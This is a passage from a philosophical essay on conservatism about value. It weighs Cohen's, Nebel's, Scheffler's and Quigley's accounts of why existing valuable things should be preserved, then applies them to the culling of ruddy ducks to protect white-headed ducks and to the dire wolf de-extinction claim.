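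If human beings will eventually die out whatever happens, the mere destruction view gives no reason of its own to delay their extinction. Its only objection to good successors would be that they will come to an end too. Someone who thinks humanity is worth preserving presumably thinks there is a reason to keep humanity going, and C3 comes closer to supplying one.

A drawback of this view is that the conservative's reason appears only when the thing does. John Broome, an economist and philosopher, raised a difficulty in *Weighing Lives* (2004) for the idea that adding people to the world is neutral, neither better nor worse than not adding them. The same difficulty arises if we say that making a valuable thing is neutral and that its value gives us reasons only afterwards. There are three possible histories for the lantern: it is never made, it lasts a year, or it lasts ten years. If never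 making it is exactly as good as each of the others, then one year should be exactly as good as ten, but surely ten is better. To accept all of this, we would have to give up transitivity, which here means the principle that two things equal in value to a third are equal to each other.

Conservatives can avoid this version by denying that creation is neutral. They can say that the lantern's value was a reason to make it, and that there is a further reason to keep it once it exists. But a similar worry applies to their preferences. They prefer the old statue while it stands but would prefer the new one if it replaced the old, and nobody can rationally prefer each of two things to the other.

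Nebel answers with an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who describe people's preferences as relative to a reference point, usually what they already have. If x is the old statue and y the new one, the conservative's preferences are

x ≻ₓ y and y ≻ᵧ x,

where the small letter shows which statue exists at the time. These are two preferences from two starting points, and a person never holds both at once.

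Tversky and Kahneman were describing how people choose, which doesn't show that choosing this way is reasonable. Nebel offers an analogy with his own life, asking whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. As a basketball player he would have far more athletic ambition and much less love of philosophy, and it seems legitimate for the attitudes he actually has to influence the answer. He also points to the philosopher Larry Temkin, who doubts that "better than" is always transitive. In one of Temkin's arguments, two years of excruciating torture in a very long life seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of torture milder still. After enough of these steps the pain is trivial, yet a life full of trivial pain seems better than the life with two years of excruciating torture.

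Indexing preferences in this way removes the contradiction, but the change of preference is just as predictable. The conservative who opposes exchanging the statues knows that she would oppose reversing the exchange a week later. This may be acceptable for statues, but it is harder to accept when replacements come one after another.

### How long a replacement stays bad

The blogger Matthew Adelstein presents such a series in *Against Conservatism About Value*. He suspects conservatives of status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things are, and he also asks them when a replacement is bad. They could say it is bad once, at the moment of the exchange, or for as long as the original would have lasted, but he thinks both answers fail.

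Suppose the first answer is right, and replacing a child subtracts 1,000 units of value at the moment it happens. If the new child would be happier by 1,500 units, the replacement is a net gain of 500, and the conservative must approve of it. Adelstein thinks this conflicts with the intuition that made conservatism attractive.

A reader of the post replied that conservatives should be moderates, who object to replacement only when the gains are marginal. This seems the right reply to the example as it stands, since the conservative reason was only pro tanto. Much of the example's force also comes from its being about a child. The child's parents love them, and it would be wrong to kill them for the sake of a happier child, whatever we think about conservatism.

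But the moderate reply doesn't address a problem with counting the loss from an exchange only once. Suppose the old statue is worth 1 unit a year, the new one is worth 1.01, and exchanging them loses 10 units. After a thousand years, the extra hundredth of a unit a year has made up for the loss, and every later year adds to the net gain. If the statues will last long enough, even a 1 per cent improvement justifies the exchange, and conservatives wanted to resist just this sort of marginal gain. Humanity may have a very long future, so counting its loss only once would give it very little protection.

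Another reader suggested making the penalty a proportion of the value the original would have gone on to produce. With a penalty of a tenth, keeping the old statue for a thousand years scores 1,000. Replacing it scores 1,010 minus 100, or 910, so the conservative keeps it. The same holds over a million years, and however long the period, the conservative will replace the statue only with one that is more than a tenth better. This seems the best way to defend the first answer, but it makes the loss count for more the longer the original would have lasted, which is very nearly the second answer.

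Adelstein's objection to the second answer begins with a barely happy person who will live for ever. In another world, a slightly happier person replaces this one after a hundred years, a still happier person replaces that one after another hundred, and so on. Suppose the first person has 10 units of happiness a year and each successor has 1 more than the last. Each replacement counts as a loss of 2 units a year for as long as the person replaced would have lived, which we can take to be for ever in every case.

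| Replacements so far | Happiness per year | Deductions per year | Score per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

Each step lowers the score, even though it makes the living person happier. After enough steps we have something like utopia, but it scores far below the one barely happy immortal.

One reader denied that this is a counterexample, arguing that we should compare whole lives. After a thousand years, the immortal has had 10,000 units, whereas a person who lives for a century at 30 units a year gets only 3,000. If what matters is how much each individual gets, the immortal's world may well be better. However, this reply wouldn't work for a series of statues, and it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the total happiness in each century matters too.

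C3 suggests a better reply. When only the first person exists, the later people in the series are merely possible, so their eventual loss doesn't yet count. At that point, the conservative should deduct 2 units a year for the first person and nothing for the others. Twenty replacements then lead to 30 − 2 = 28, which is much better than 10. The score of −10 comes from adding up deductions made from twenty different starting points. Adelstein's argument works only if "better than" is transitive across all these starting points, and a conservative who indexes preferences as Nebel does can deny that it is.

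This reply means the conservative need not condemn utopia, but she may still be unable to reach it. Suppose the series has twenty steps and she decides at each one whether to go on. At the last step she would have to give up someone with 29 units for someone with 30, and she refuses because the loss counts for 2 and the gain is only 1. At the step before, she can foresee that refusal, so she is really choosing between 28 and 29, and she refuses again. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step. Unless she can bind herself in advance, she never takes the first step, even though she thinks the end of the series would be far better than the beginning.

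## A lost book and its substitute: three explanations of the reason to preserve

Nebel thinks it is a mistake for a conservative to always keep whichever statue is standing, because this sometimes means siding with a substitute against the original. His example is the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Suppose scholars find what looks like a copy, but it turns out to be a fake written by Averroes, a twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle. The fake is good enough to have final value. If we could get Aristotle's own book back only by destroying the fake, Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so, because our loyalty should be to the original.

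This is a test only if Aristotle's book is really gone, because fetching a surviving copy from a monastery cellar would be another way of preserving something that exists. So we can suppose that the last copy burned long ago and that we have a near-magical way to bring the text back. A reason that protects only existing things then favours Averroes. Nebel makes the same point about All Souls, imagining that it admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the fellows could reverse all this the next day, Cohen would surely want them to, yet his principle seems to protect the record label, provided it has some final value.

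Nebel compares three explanations of why we should preserve valuable things. Cohen thought it was enough that they exist and are valuable. Scheffler suggests in *The Afterlife* (2012) that the reason depends on our valuing them. Nebel himself proposes that it depends on what is good for the things themselves.

### When existing is enough

Nebel calls Cohen's view existential conservatism. It holds that if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when something as good or better could replace it. The fake *Poetics* is one of four problems that Nebel raises for this view.

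Another problem is that it doesn't explain why losing a thing is worse than losing its value. Cohen's answer was that someone who happily exchanges a fine statue for a slightly better one has treated it as a mere vessel for value. Nebel agrees that we should care about the bearers of value, not just value, but he denies that this implies a bias towards existing bearers. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses but acquire another of her dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had merely been useful. Quigley makes a similar point by adapting an example of Scheffler's, in which Jill, a painter, is neither a maximiser nor a conservative. She wants to paint new pictures but has no interest in the total amount of art in the world or in preserving existing art, and she might destroy one of her canvases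 to make another that she knows will be worse.

Cohen could say that the reason to preserve existing things is basic and has no further explanation. This is harder to accept because his principle gives the wrong answers in other cases. We may be sorry when the tide takes a sandcastle or rain washes away a chalk drawing, but we have no reason to make these things last as long as possible. Cohen could exempt them, as he exempted bonfires. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has suggested that conversations and musical performances would be worth less if they went on forever, and one could say the same about chalk drawings. But a person who lets a drawing fade because a permanent one would be less valuable seems to care about its value rather than about the drawing, which was Cohen's complaint against the maximiser. Nebel adds that even if we could make the drawing permanent without changing its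 value, we would have no conservative reason to do so.

Sensory pleasures raise a similar problem for existential conservatism. The pleasant warmth of a bath is good for its own sake, so while it lasts it is an existing thing with final value. The view therefore implies that you have some reason not to replace it with a slightly nicer sensation, which seems false. Nebel limits this objection to purely sensory pleasures. A parent enjoying a child's success wouldn't welcome an abrupt switch to a greater enjoyment of dinner, because the parent's pleasure is a response to something else that matters.

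According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view of restoring things favours a new thing over the one it replaced, regarded this as a shortcoming, and hinted that personal value might help.

Nebel doesn't claim that any of this is decisive. A conservative could retreat to C1, the weaker claim that there is reason to preserve *some* valuable things, and exclude chalk drawings and warm baths. But she would then have to say what colleges have that baths lack, and it can't be existence or final value, because baths have both.

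### What valuing involves

Most of us believe that many things are valuable without valuing them ourselves. You can think an opera house is a fine institution and, because you dislike opera, hardly mind when it closes. Scheffler therefore describes valuing as a syndrome of attitudes, of which believing a thing valuable is only one. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, lists four conditions from Scheffler's account and illustrates them with operagoing. Someone who values it

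- believes that going to the opera is worthwhile;
- is liable to feel various emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance;
- experiences these emotions as appropriate, and so isn't embarrassed by them;
- tends to treat facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do.

In an interview with Marshall, in *death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler stressed that this is an account of valuing, not of what makes things valuable.

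Wanting a thing to last is very nearly part of valuing it. Scheffler finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between the two, and it would be hard to believe someone who said she valued a friendship but didn't care whether it continued. Nebel turns this into an argument for what he calls attitudinal conservatism:

1. If we value a thing, we see ourselves as having reason to preserve it.
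2. If the thing is worth valuing, we really do have that reason.
3. So if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something as good or better could replace it.

This doesn't yet explain the bias towards existing things. In Nebel's summary, Scheffler adds that valuing involves attachment, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that we can be acquainted only with what exists. You may be sure you will love a painting that somebody will paint next year, but you can't be attached to it yet. Before an exchange, then, you can be attached only to the thing you would give up.

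All four problems now have some answer. We regret losing a thing, and not just its value, because we were attached to it. We can let the chalk drawing fade because its short life is part of what we value about it. We are seldom attached to a particular sensation, such as the pleasure of one bath, but we may be attached to a kind of sensation. We might reasonably regret it if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure, even if they gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure. In the case of the *Poetics*, it takes time to grow attached to the fake, and meanwhile we might still be attached to Aristotle's book. Nebel thinks it would be acceptable if our loyalty eventually moved to Averroes.

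A reason that depends on our attitudes might seem unable to protect anything for long, since people die. Scheffler would reply that much of what we do is meant to overcome this problem. We make wills, and we take part in traditions, which he describes as practices for preserving what people value beyond a single lifetime or generation. Through a tradition, new people come to value the same things and so have their own reasons to preserve them. But a tradition protects a thing only while there are such people.

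Nebel objects mainly that attitudinal conservatism protects too little. He doesn't value opera, Slavic literature or your children, but he thinks he would be wrong to allow their destruction if he could easily prevent it, even to make way for things he does value. One reply is that their destruction would harm *you*, and everyone has reason to prevent harm to others. Quigley finds this convincing. Nebel thinks it fails when the replacement more than compensates you. Suppose losing your favourite theatre would lower your well-being by 10 units, but its replacement, which you would come to love, would raise it by 11. Concern for your well-being favours the exchange. Nebel thinks your neighbour should still prevent the exchange if that is easy, because the neighbour has the same reasons to preserve the theatre as you.

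A great painting or an ecosystem may have value that no one has recognised. Perhaps people ought to value it, but since nobody does, destroying it breaks no attachment. Distant planets and untouched wildernesses are even harder for Scheffler to account for, because we *can't* value them if valuing requires acquaintance. Nebel thinks we would have reason to preserve them even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones. The 2008 workshop showed that not everyone shares this intuition, so it is weaker evidence than the case of your children.

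The acquaintance requirement also threatens the answer about the *Poetics*. Nobody alive has read Aristotle's second book, so if we are attached to anything, it must be to our thought of it. But an architect can be just as attached to the thought of a building that doesn't exist yet. If attachment to a thought gives us reason to bring back the book, it should also give the architect reason to build the building, and the bias towards the past and present disappears. Nebel considers the reply that we usually remember the past in more detail, and more accurately, than we imagine the future. That may be true of a childhood home, but the architect has detailed drawings, while we can only guess what Aristotle wrote.

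### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel thinks the maximiser goes wrong by treating value like mass, a view he associates with Moore. If you replace a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object, you lose no mass. If goodness worked the same way, replacing a statue with an equally good one would lose no goodness, and a person would be just a place where some goodness was located.

He proposes two other kinds of value. A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people are. Kantians have something like this in mind when they say that people have dignity rather than a price. Status-value isn't a quantity we should try to increase. The second kind is a thing's own good, meaning how well or badly things go for it. Your good is a quantity in some sense, and we have reason to promote it, but your good and mine are separate quantities, and their sum isn't the good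 of any person.

If a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for it. This leads Nebel to object-affecting conservatism, the view that if a thing has status-value and would be better off if it lasted, that benefit is our reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something no less worth caring about. This view gives us no reason to help the Nazi Party survive, because although things can go well or badly for the party, it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

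Nebel explains the bias towards existing things with a principle that many philosophers accept for independent reasons: it can't be better for a person to come into existence than never to exist. On some versions, this is because if she never existed, there would be no one for whom that was worse. The same principle can be applied to the two statues from the first section. If the sculptor breaks up the old statue, that is bad for the old statue. If he leaves it alone, the new one never exists, which isn't bad for the new one. Concern for how things go for statues therefore counts entirely in favour of keeping the old one. The new statue's greater beauty may still be a reason to make it, but not one that concerns the statue's own good.

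Nebel argues that destruction can be bad for a thing, even though the thing no longer exists afterwards, because we can compare whole lives. Suppose a woman could die at 40 or live happily to 80. The longer life is better for her, and we can say so without claiming that she would be badly off at 60 if she were already dead. But when someone never exists, there is no life to compare with the one she would have had.

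Lasting longer isn't always better, though. If an artist meant a pavement drawing to last until the next heavy rain, hosing it off that afternoon may be bad for the drawing, but making it permanent may do it no good. Likewise, it may be bad for a performance to stop halfway through a song, but not at the end. Pleasure is different because it has no status-value. We want it as an end and not just as a means, but we want it for the sake of the person who feels it, not out of concern for the sensation.

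### Can things go badly for a sculpture?

How much this view protects depends on which things have a good of their own. On the narrowest view, only people and other sentient beings do. Richard Kraut also includes artefacts, purposeful activities and plants, which do better with water and sunlight. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that things can be good for any object, but that the good of a natural inanimate object depends on what humans want. L. W. Sumner is willing to say that even mountains and stars fare better or worse on some scale of perfection, but doubts that we have any reason to want them to fare better, since they have no point of view.

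Nebel prefers the broader views and supports them with comparisons. Chipping a sculpture is bad for it, and grinding it up to reuse the material is worse. Dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem is bad for it, and bulldozing it is worse. Breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and ending the friendship is worse.

These comparisons all sound right. But rust is bad for a car and being crushed is worse, and few people conclude that they should preserve old cars for the cars' sake. Nebel can reply that an ordinary car has no status-value, but then the comparisons establish only half of what he needs, because a sculpture may have a good of its own and still be worth caring about only for the sake of the people who enjoy it. Sumner took a similar position about mountains. Friendship looks like a stronger case, since most of us care about a friendship in something like the way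 Nebel describes, although this is hard to separate from caring about the friend. For the view to apply to humanity, humanity would need both status-value and a good that is more than the good of individual people.

The example of the unseen planet is also weaker than it looks. Nebel counts it as an advantage of his view that we can have reason to preserve a thing without having any connection with it. But if Thomson is right, what is good for a planet depends on human wants, and it is unclear what anyone could want for a planet that no one knows about. Nebel also mentions the idea that something is good for a natural object if it makes the object a better specimen of its kind. On that idea, what is good for a planet doesn't depend on human wants, but it is hard to care whether a planet is a good specimen.

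Object-affecting conservatism has a further problem with the *Poetics*. Nebel says that we may have reason to restore Aristotle's book if its resumed existence would be good for it, and also some reason not to destroy Averroes's. He thinks the reason to restore the original is stronger because the fake is less worth caring about. Quigley objects that if the original is worth more, there is no puzzle about why we should bring it back, so the case doesn't test conservatism. The same goes for All Souls and the record label. To test the view, we have to suppose that the two books are equally valuable. Another five centuries of readers would then seem to be as good for one as for the other, so object-affecting conservatism gives us equal reason to restore the original and to keep the fake. Quigley thinks the fake should even have the advantage, because only the original has already suffered the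 harm of destruction.

### Attachment to what has gone

Quigley thinks that only something like Scheffler's approach can explain our attitude to lost things, because this attitude outlasts the thing itself but fades over time. A month after the record label moves into All Souls, the fellows would be desperate to have the old college back. Sixty years later, hardly anyone would remember the old college, and there might well be a campaign to save the label.

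To capture this, Quigley replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and can outlast its object. We become familiar with things by paying attention to them over time. This can happen quickly, as when someone rebuilds a car's engine over a few weeks, or slowly, as with a house. Someone too absorbed in work to notice the house might live there for years without becoming attached to it. You remain familiar with your childhood home after its demolition, even if you are no longer acquainted with it. Severing an attachment is painful, so there is a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over one that nobody is attached to.

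Nebel worried that attachment to thoughts would make plans as important as memories. Quigley accepts this in special cases. Suppose someone has spent years designing her dream house, down to the decor, and you are going to build her a house as a gift. It seems better to build her design than a very different and slightly more valuable house, even if you can reliably predict that she would come to value the other house slightly more. Attachment can therefore be a reason to favour something that has never existed. It is usually a reason to favour existing things only because they are much easier to become familiar with.

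Quigley also drops the requirement that the thing be valuable. Cohen was attached to his pencil eraser though he didn't think it was especially valuable, and he classed this attachment as personal valuing. Scheffler's conservatism leaves such things out, because he thinks valuing something includes believing that it is valuable. Kubala argues that valuing doesn't require this belief. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. Rafael watches the matches, studies the German players and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He isn't ashamed of this, but he denies that football is worthwhile. If Kubala is right that Rafael values football, it is natural for Quigley to treat the eraser and the college alike.

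Even attachments to bad things have some moral weight on Quigley's account, though not on Cohen's. For example, people may have settled innocently in suburbs that turn out to be unjust and bad for the climate. Justice may require the suburbs to change, but Quigley thinks the residents' loss is still a morally significant harm.

If our reasons to preserve things come from our attachments, we might wonder whether we should have these attachments. Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future depend on our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value. In a review of the book, Greaves replies that this may only describe how we already care. Someone who asked why we should worry about future generations might now ask "why love humanity?", which is a similar question.

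Quigley answers this kind of challenge with Cohen's idea of accepting the given. A person who is always ready to exchange a spouse or a home for a slightly better one is unlikely to be content, even if the exchanges go well. So it is good to be disposed to accept much of what we have. This disposition can't depend on constant calculation, because much of its benefit comes from not making comparisons. When we do make them, Quigley suggests that a reasonable conservative might value a familiar thing at 1.2 times its objective value, but that three times would be excessive. A familiar statue worth 100 would then count as 120, so the conservative would keep it over a replacement worth 115 but not over one worth 125. In Bader's terms, Δ is a fifth of the thing's objective value, but only for people who are familiar with it.

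Quigley concludes that conservatism doesn't conflict with maximising value, because a maximiser can count both the pain of severing attachments and the benefits of being disposed to form them. A follower of Cohen would find this explanation hard to accept. Nobody was especially fond of the old statue in the square, so on Quigley's account there is no conservative reason to keep it. And if the fellows could take a pill that painlessly ended their attachment to All Souls, most of their reason to keep the college would disappear too, leaving only whatever is bad about being disposed to take such pills.

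Quigley replies that conservatism was supposed to explain an ordinary human tendency, and that concern for remote ecosystems isn't an everyday intuition. Many people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, whose status-value is surely less doubtful than a planet's. This is a fair point about what people are like, but it doesn't show much about what reasons they have, since many who eat the pigs would probably admit, if pressed, that pigs matter.

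A conservative can combine these accounts. Nebel offers his principle only as a sufficient condition, so she could use it for people and friendships and appeal to attachment for the eraser. The table shows how each account treats the main cases. Quigley doesn't discuss chalk drawings or passing pleasures, so the entries for those are what familiarity seems to imply.

| Case | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting | Quigley's attachment account |
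|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake *Poetics* or the lost original, equally valuable | Keep the fake | Restore the original, if we can still be attached to it | A tie, or keep the fake | Restore the original, until the attachment fades |
| Chalk drawing | Preserve it | Let it fade, if we value it as short-lived | Let it fade when the artist intended | Little reason to preserve it |
| Passing sensory pleasure | Some reason to keep it | Take the better one | Take the better one | Take the better one |
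| Theatre that only your neighbour values | Preserve it | Only the reason not to harm your neighbour | Preserve it, if it has status-value and lasting is good for it | Only the reason not to harm your neighbour |
| Beautiful planet nobody has seen | Preserve it | No reason | Preserve it, if it has status-value and lasting is good for it | No conservative reason |
| Favourite eraser | No reason | No reason | Probably no reason | Keep it |

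## The white-headed duck and the dire wolf: preserving species

A species, like a college, lasts while its members come and go. Every white-headed duck alive in 1980 has died, but Spain has far more white-headed ducks now than it had then. If the species itself is valuable, in addition to the individual birds, it is the kind of bearer of value that the case for preserving humanity needs. The white-headed duck is a useful test because, according to the governments concerned, the main danger to it in Europe is interbreeding with a related species, rather than hunting or the draining of lakes.

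### How a duck could vanish without leaving fewer ducks

The ruddy duck, a relative of the white-headed duck, is a North American species that wildfowl collectors brought to Britain in the 1940s. Some escaped and bred, and by January 2000 about 6,000 lived wild in the United Kingdom. Others reached Spain and began to mate with white-headed ducks in the early 1990s. Spain had 22 white-headed ducks in the 1970s and now has about 2,000 after years of costly protection, according to the Non-native Species Secretariat's *Ruddy Duck Project*, an official British history.

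If the interbreeding continued, Spain might end up with just as many ducks, all of them hybrids, which would dive and nest in the reeds as white-headed ducks do. The white-headed duck also lives further east, in Turkey and central Asia, so this is a case of extinction only if we imagine the hybrids taking over there too.

The British government decided to shoot the ruddy ducks. Henderson (2013), in *UK Ruddy Duck Eradication Programme*, reports that 134 were killed in small trials from 1993 to 1995, 5,065 in larger trials from 1999 to 2005, and over 7,300 in the national programme that followed. The total by July 2013 was about 12,500, roughly twice the peak population, because the birds kept breeding while the shooting was still on a small scale. About 50 remained. *Programme d’éradication de l’Érismature rousse au Royaume-Uni* (Espèces exotiques envahissantes, 2023), a French case study,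 puts the cost of the main phase, from 2005 to 2011, at £3.3 million for 7,100 birds, or about £465 each.

The last birds are harder to find. *Expert Meeting on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), a report of a November 2024 meeting under the Bern Convention, the European wildlife treaty, estimates that 11 were left in the United Kingdom. Marksmen there shot only three between January 2022 and May 2024. The Netherlands still had 75 in 2023, and a pair had bred in Belgium after several years without breeding. The experts expected some countries to miss the target of eliminating the wild population by 2025.

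Conservation charities supported the killing, but the campaign group Animal Aid opposed it. Animal Aid's *Government’s wildlife massacre continues (and guess who is paying for it?)* describes the hybrids as healthy and robust, says shooting each remaining bird costs £2,400, and accuses the government of killing "in the name of blood purity". Animal Aid's *Ruddy Ducks* blames hunting and habitat loss for the white-headed duck's troubles, and recommends dipping eggs in paraffin as a humane alternative to shooting. The dispute is partly about facts and methods. Spain has banned hunting of the white-headed duck, and European law protects its main breeding and wintering sites. Henderson accepts that treating eggs works in some places but calls it very labour-intensive.

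The remark about blood purity raises a question that better information would not settle. If the hybrids would be as healthy and numerous as the white-headed ducks, what could justify killing about six ruddy ducks for every white-headed duck in Spain?

### Usefulness, welfare, rarity and history

The usefulness of white-headed ducks probably could not justify so much killing. Some species give us medicines or keep an ecosystem going, but a lake full of hybrid ducks would presumably work about as well as a lake full of white-headed ducks. We can't be certain of this, and uncertainty is a reason for caution. But it would be a weak justification for the killing, and it would no longer apply if ecologists found that the hybrids played the same role.

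Concern for individual animals counts against the programme. An essay published by IAI, a British philosophy organisation, argues that the most compelling reason to worry about extinction is the harm the process usually does to members of the species. The programme kills ruddy ducks to stop them from interbreeding with white-headed ducks, yet raising healthy hybrid ducklings does not harm a white-headed duck. This objection applies even if the marksmen rarely hit the wrong bird. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, they shot five ducks of other species and more than 4,200 ruddy ducks.

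The Wildfowl & Wetlands Trust's *Eradication of the Ruddy Duck Oxyura jamaicensis in the Western Palaearctic* (2020) describes ruddy ducks as common and widespread in North America. White-headed ducks are much rarer, but rarity by itself doesn't make anything valuable. A misprinted tax form may be the only one of its kind without being valuable. The first hybrids were also rarer than either parent species, so someone who valued rarity for its own sake should have protected them above all. Rarity seems to matter only when a thing is already valuable for another reason, because then we have fewer chances to save it.

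The philosopher Ben Bradley makes a more promising suggestion in *The Value of Endangered Species* (2001). He thinks endangered species may have contributory value, the value a thing has by making a larger whole better. If a world with many kinds of living things is better than a world with few, each kind matters for what it adds to the variety. This would explain why the last thousand members of a species seem to matter more than a thousand sparrows, even though a sparrow's life may be just as good for the sparrow.

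Whether a concern for variety supports the shooting depends on what would have happened otherwise. If ruddy ducks had kept arriving until the ducks in Spain were effectively ruddy ducks, the world would have gone from two kinds of duck to one. But the mixture might have settled into a stable new kind with its own plumage and habits. There would still have been two kinds, because ruddy ducks would still live in North America. A concern for variety would give us no reason to prevent that change, and would give us a reason to welcome it if the new kind were slightly more distinctive than the white-headed duck. Such a concern can therefore protect the number of kinds without protecting any particular one.

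The white-headed duck's evolutionary history might make it more valuable than a stable hybrid, which would be only decades old as a kind. Sass's maximiser could count that history just as he counts the history of a cathedral. But the hybrids would descend from both species and so inherit both histories. Only the separation between the species would end, and it isn't obvious that unmixed ancestry is worth more. If the hybrids are just as valuable even when we count the history generously, anyone who wants to keep the white-headed duck must care about it as the particular thing it is.

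### Whether a species has value of its own

Holmes Rolston, one of the founders of environmental ethics, thought species matter in their own right. In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985) he treats a species as a form of life that individuals carry for a while and pass on. He calls its destruction "superkilling", because it ends the form as well as the individuals and prevents any more from coming into existence. He discusses San Clemente Island, off California, where officials wanted to shoot about 2,000 feral goats to save three endangered plant species. The plan meant killing several goats for each plant known to survive. Plants feel nothing, so the welfare of individuals could not justify the plan, but Rolston thought the survival of a species could come first in such cases.

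He also thinks that what is good for a species can differ from what is good for its members. When wolves catch the slowest elk, those elk die in pain, but later generations of elk are faster. If he is right, Nebel's object-affecting conservatism could apply to species, and merging into a population of hybrids might be bad for the white-headed duck as a species, even though it is bad for no individual duck.

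Natural selection is a weak foundation for this, though, because it mostly favours traits that help individuals leave more offspring, whether or not those traits help the species last. A white-headed duck with ten healthy hybrid descendants has reproduced just as successfully as one with ten white-headed descendants. In *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986), Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, raises the related worry that if we count the needs of things without feelings, it is hard to explain why a car's need for oil shouldn't count as well.

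Sober finds a better model in works of art. People want to keep a painting without supposing that it needs anything, and they can care more about the composition than about any patch of paint in it. Mogensen similarly notes that, on some views, species may matter morally in their own right although they have no interests. If so, the white-headed duck is like Cohen's Tintoretto. It is worth cherishing, and the interbreeding would replace it with something no worse.

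The most serious objection is that species, unlike paintings, may not have clear boundaries. On one common definition, a species is a group of populations whose members interbreed with each other but not with outsiders. White-headed and ruddy ducks interbreed and have fertile young, so on a strict reading they could always have been two varieties of one species, separated by an ocean. On other definitions, based on ancestry or appearance, they are two species. Biologists choose between these definitions partly for convenience, and their choice makes no difference to the ducks. It would be very strange if the justification for 12,500 deaths depended on that choice.

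Biologists also sometimes discover that what they took for one species is really two that only a genetic test can tell apart. If one of two such worm species gradually replaced the other, few people would think the loss comparable to losing the white-headed duck. Yet if species had value simply as species, the two losses should be of the same sort. Perhaps people really value beauty or a distinctive way of life, which the duck has and the worm seems to lack.

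A conservative can reply that any lineage with a character of its own has value, whatever biologists call it. This seems right, but it means that a great many lineages have value. They may include the wild ruddy ducks of Britain, which had bred there for 45 years when the national programme began. Henderson reports that some birdwatchers and nature reserve staff were hostile to the shooting, presumably because they had grown fond of the ducks. The conservative can still side with the white-headed duck, because the ruddy duck survives in America and only a young offshoot of it would be lost. But she has to admit that there is something to preserve on both sides. If she agrees with Bader about respect, she may even refuse to destroy one to save the other.

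### Whether an edited wolf restores a lost species

If we could bring a species back, shooting the ruddy ducks would matter much less. We could freeze cells from a few hundred white-headed ducks, leave the ruddy ducks alone, and make more white-headed ducks whenever we wanted.

In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences claimed to have brought back the dire wolf, a large relative of the grey wolf that died out about 12,000 years ago. *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025) reports the birth of three pups. The company's scientists read dire wolf DNA from a tooth and an ear bone, edited grey wolf cells to imitate some of the dire wolf's traits, such as its greater size, and produced the pups by cloning. The company says it made 20 edits in 14 genes. LabOnline's *Colossal announces 'de-extinction' of the dire wolf* gives Colossal's estimate that the two species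 share 99.5 per cent of their DNA. In a genome of about 2.4 billion letters, the remaining 0.5 per cent is about 12 million differences.

Specialists rejected the claim within days. *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), by the IUCN Canid Specialist Group, the leading international body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, denies that the pups are dire wolves or even proxies for them, meaning substitutes that benefit conservation. The group found no evidence that the pups had the body or behaviour of a dire wolf rather than a grey wolf. It added that we know little about how dire wolves behaved, and that much of their prey, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, is also extinct.

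Colossal says its project fully meets the IUCN's guiding principles on proxies. But Philip Seddon, the zoologist who chaired the group that devised them, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever".

The specialists seem right about these three animals, so the animals are a poor test of whether a copy could ever restore what was lost. They are like a new treatise on comedy that contains twenty of Aristotle's sentences. A better test would be a case in which a later company matched all 12 million differences and raised animals that even a zoologist with a time machine could not tell from the originals.

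Whether the dire wolf would then be back depends on whether a species is more like a text or a family. An accurate copy brings back a lost text, however long the gap, but a family that has died out does not come back when strangers have children who look just like its members. The philosopher David Hull thought species were more like families. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), he argued that if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved, they would be a new species because they had a different origin. The perfect dire wolves are harder to classify. Their mothers would not be dire wolves, but the company would have copied their genes from dire wolf bones, and perhaps this counts as an unusual kind of descent.

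A conservative can object to the plan to freeze duck cells whether species are like families or like texts. If they are like families and the new ducks would be mere lookalikes, the plan would replace the white-headed duck rather than preserve it. If they are like texts, the species would survive with an interruption, but we would have let a living population disappear because we expected to make another. The objection would be weaker in that case, because fifty years without white-headed ducks is a much smaller loss than losing them forever, and it might be worth accepting to spare 12,500 birds. Whether we have any reason to restore a species that has already gone is the problem that the lost *Poetics* raised.

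### New species as a consolation

Even if we can't bring back old species, new ones continue to appear. The ecologist Chris Thomas argues in *Inheritors of the Earth* (2017) that people who count extinctions tend to overlook the species that human activity helps to create. When we carry plants and animals around the world, related species that would otherwise never have met can interbreed, and some of their hybrids become new species. One is the York groundsel, a small yellow-flowered weed that arose when a ragwort introduced from Sicily crossed with common groundsel. Botanists found it in York in 1979. Thomas doesn't deny that humans are destroying species quickly, which some people hold against humanity itself, but he thinks we should be readier to welcome the new ones.

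The dire wolf may have begun as a hybrid. National Geographic reports a preliminary analysis by Colossal's team suggesting that two earlier lines of canids interbred about 4.5 million years ago, although LabOnline gives the company's date as between 3.5 and 2.5 million. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to hybrids because they are impure, since that objection might have led them to prevent an animal that some people now want back.

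Thomas's point should also console people who care mainly about variety. If a species of duck disappears and a new species of groundsel appears, the number of species stays the same. They might object that the duck contributes more to the variety of life than a new groundsel does, but a sufficiently remarkable new species would make up for that.

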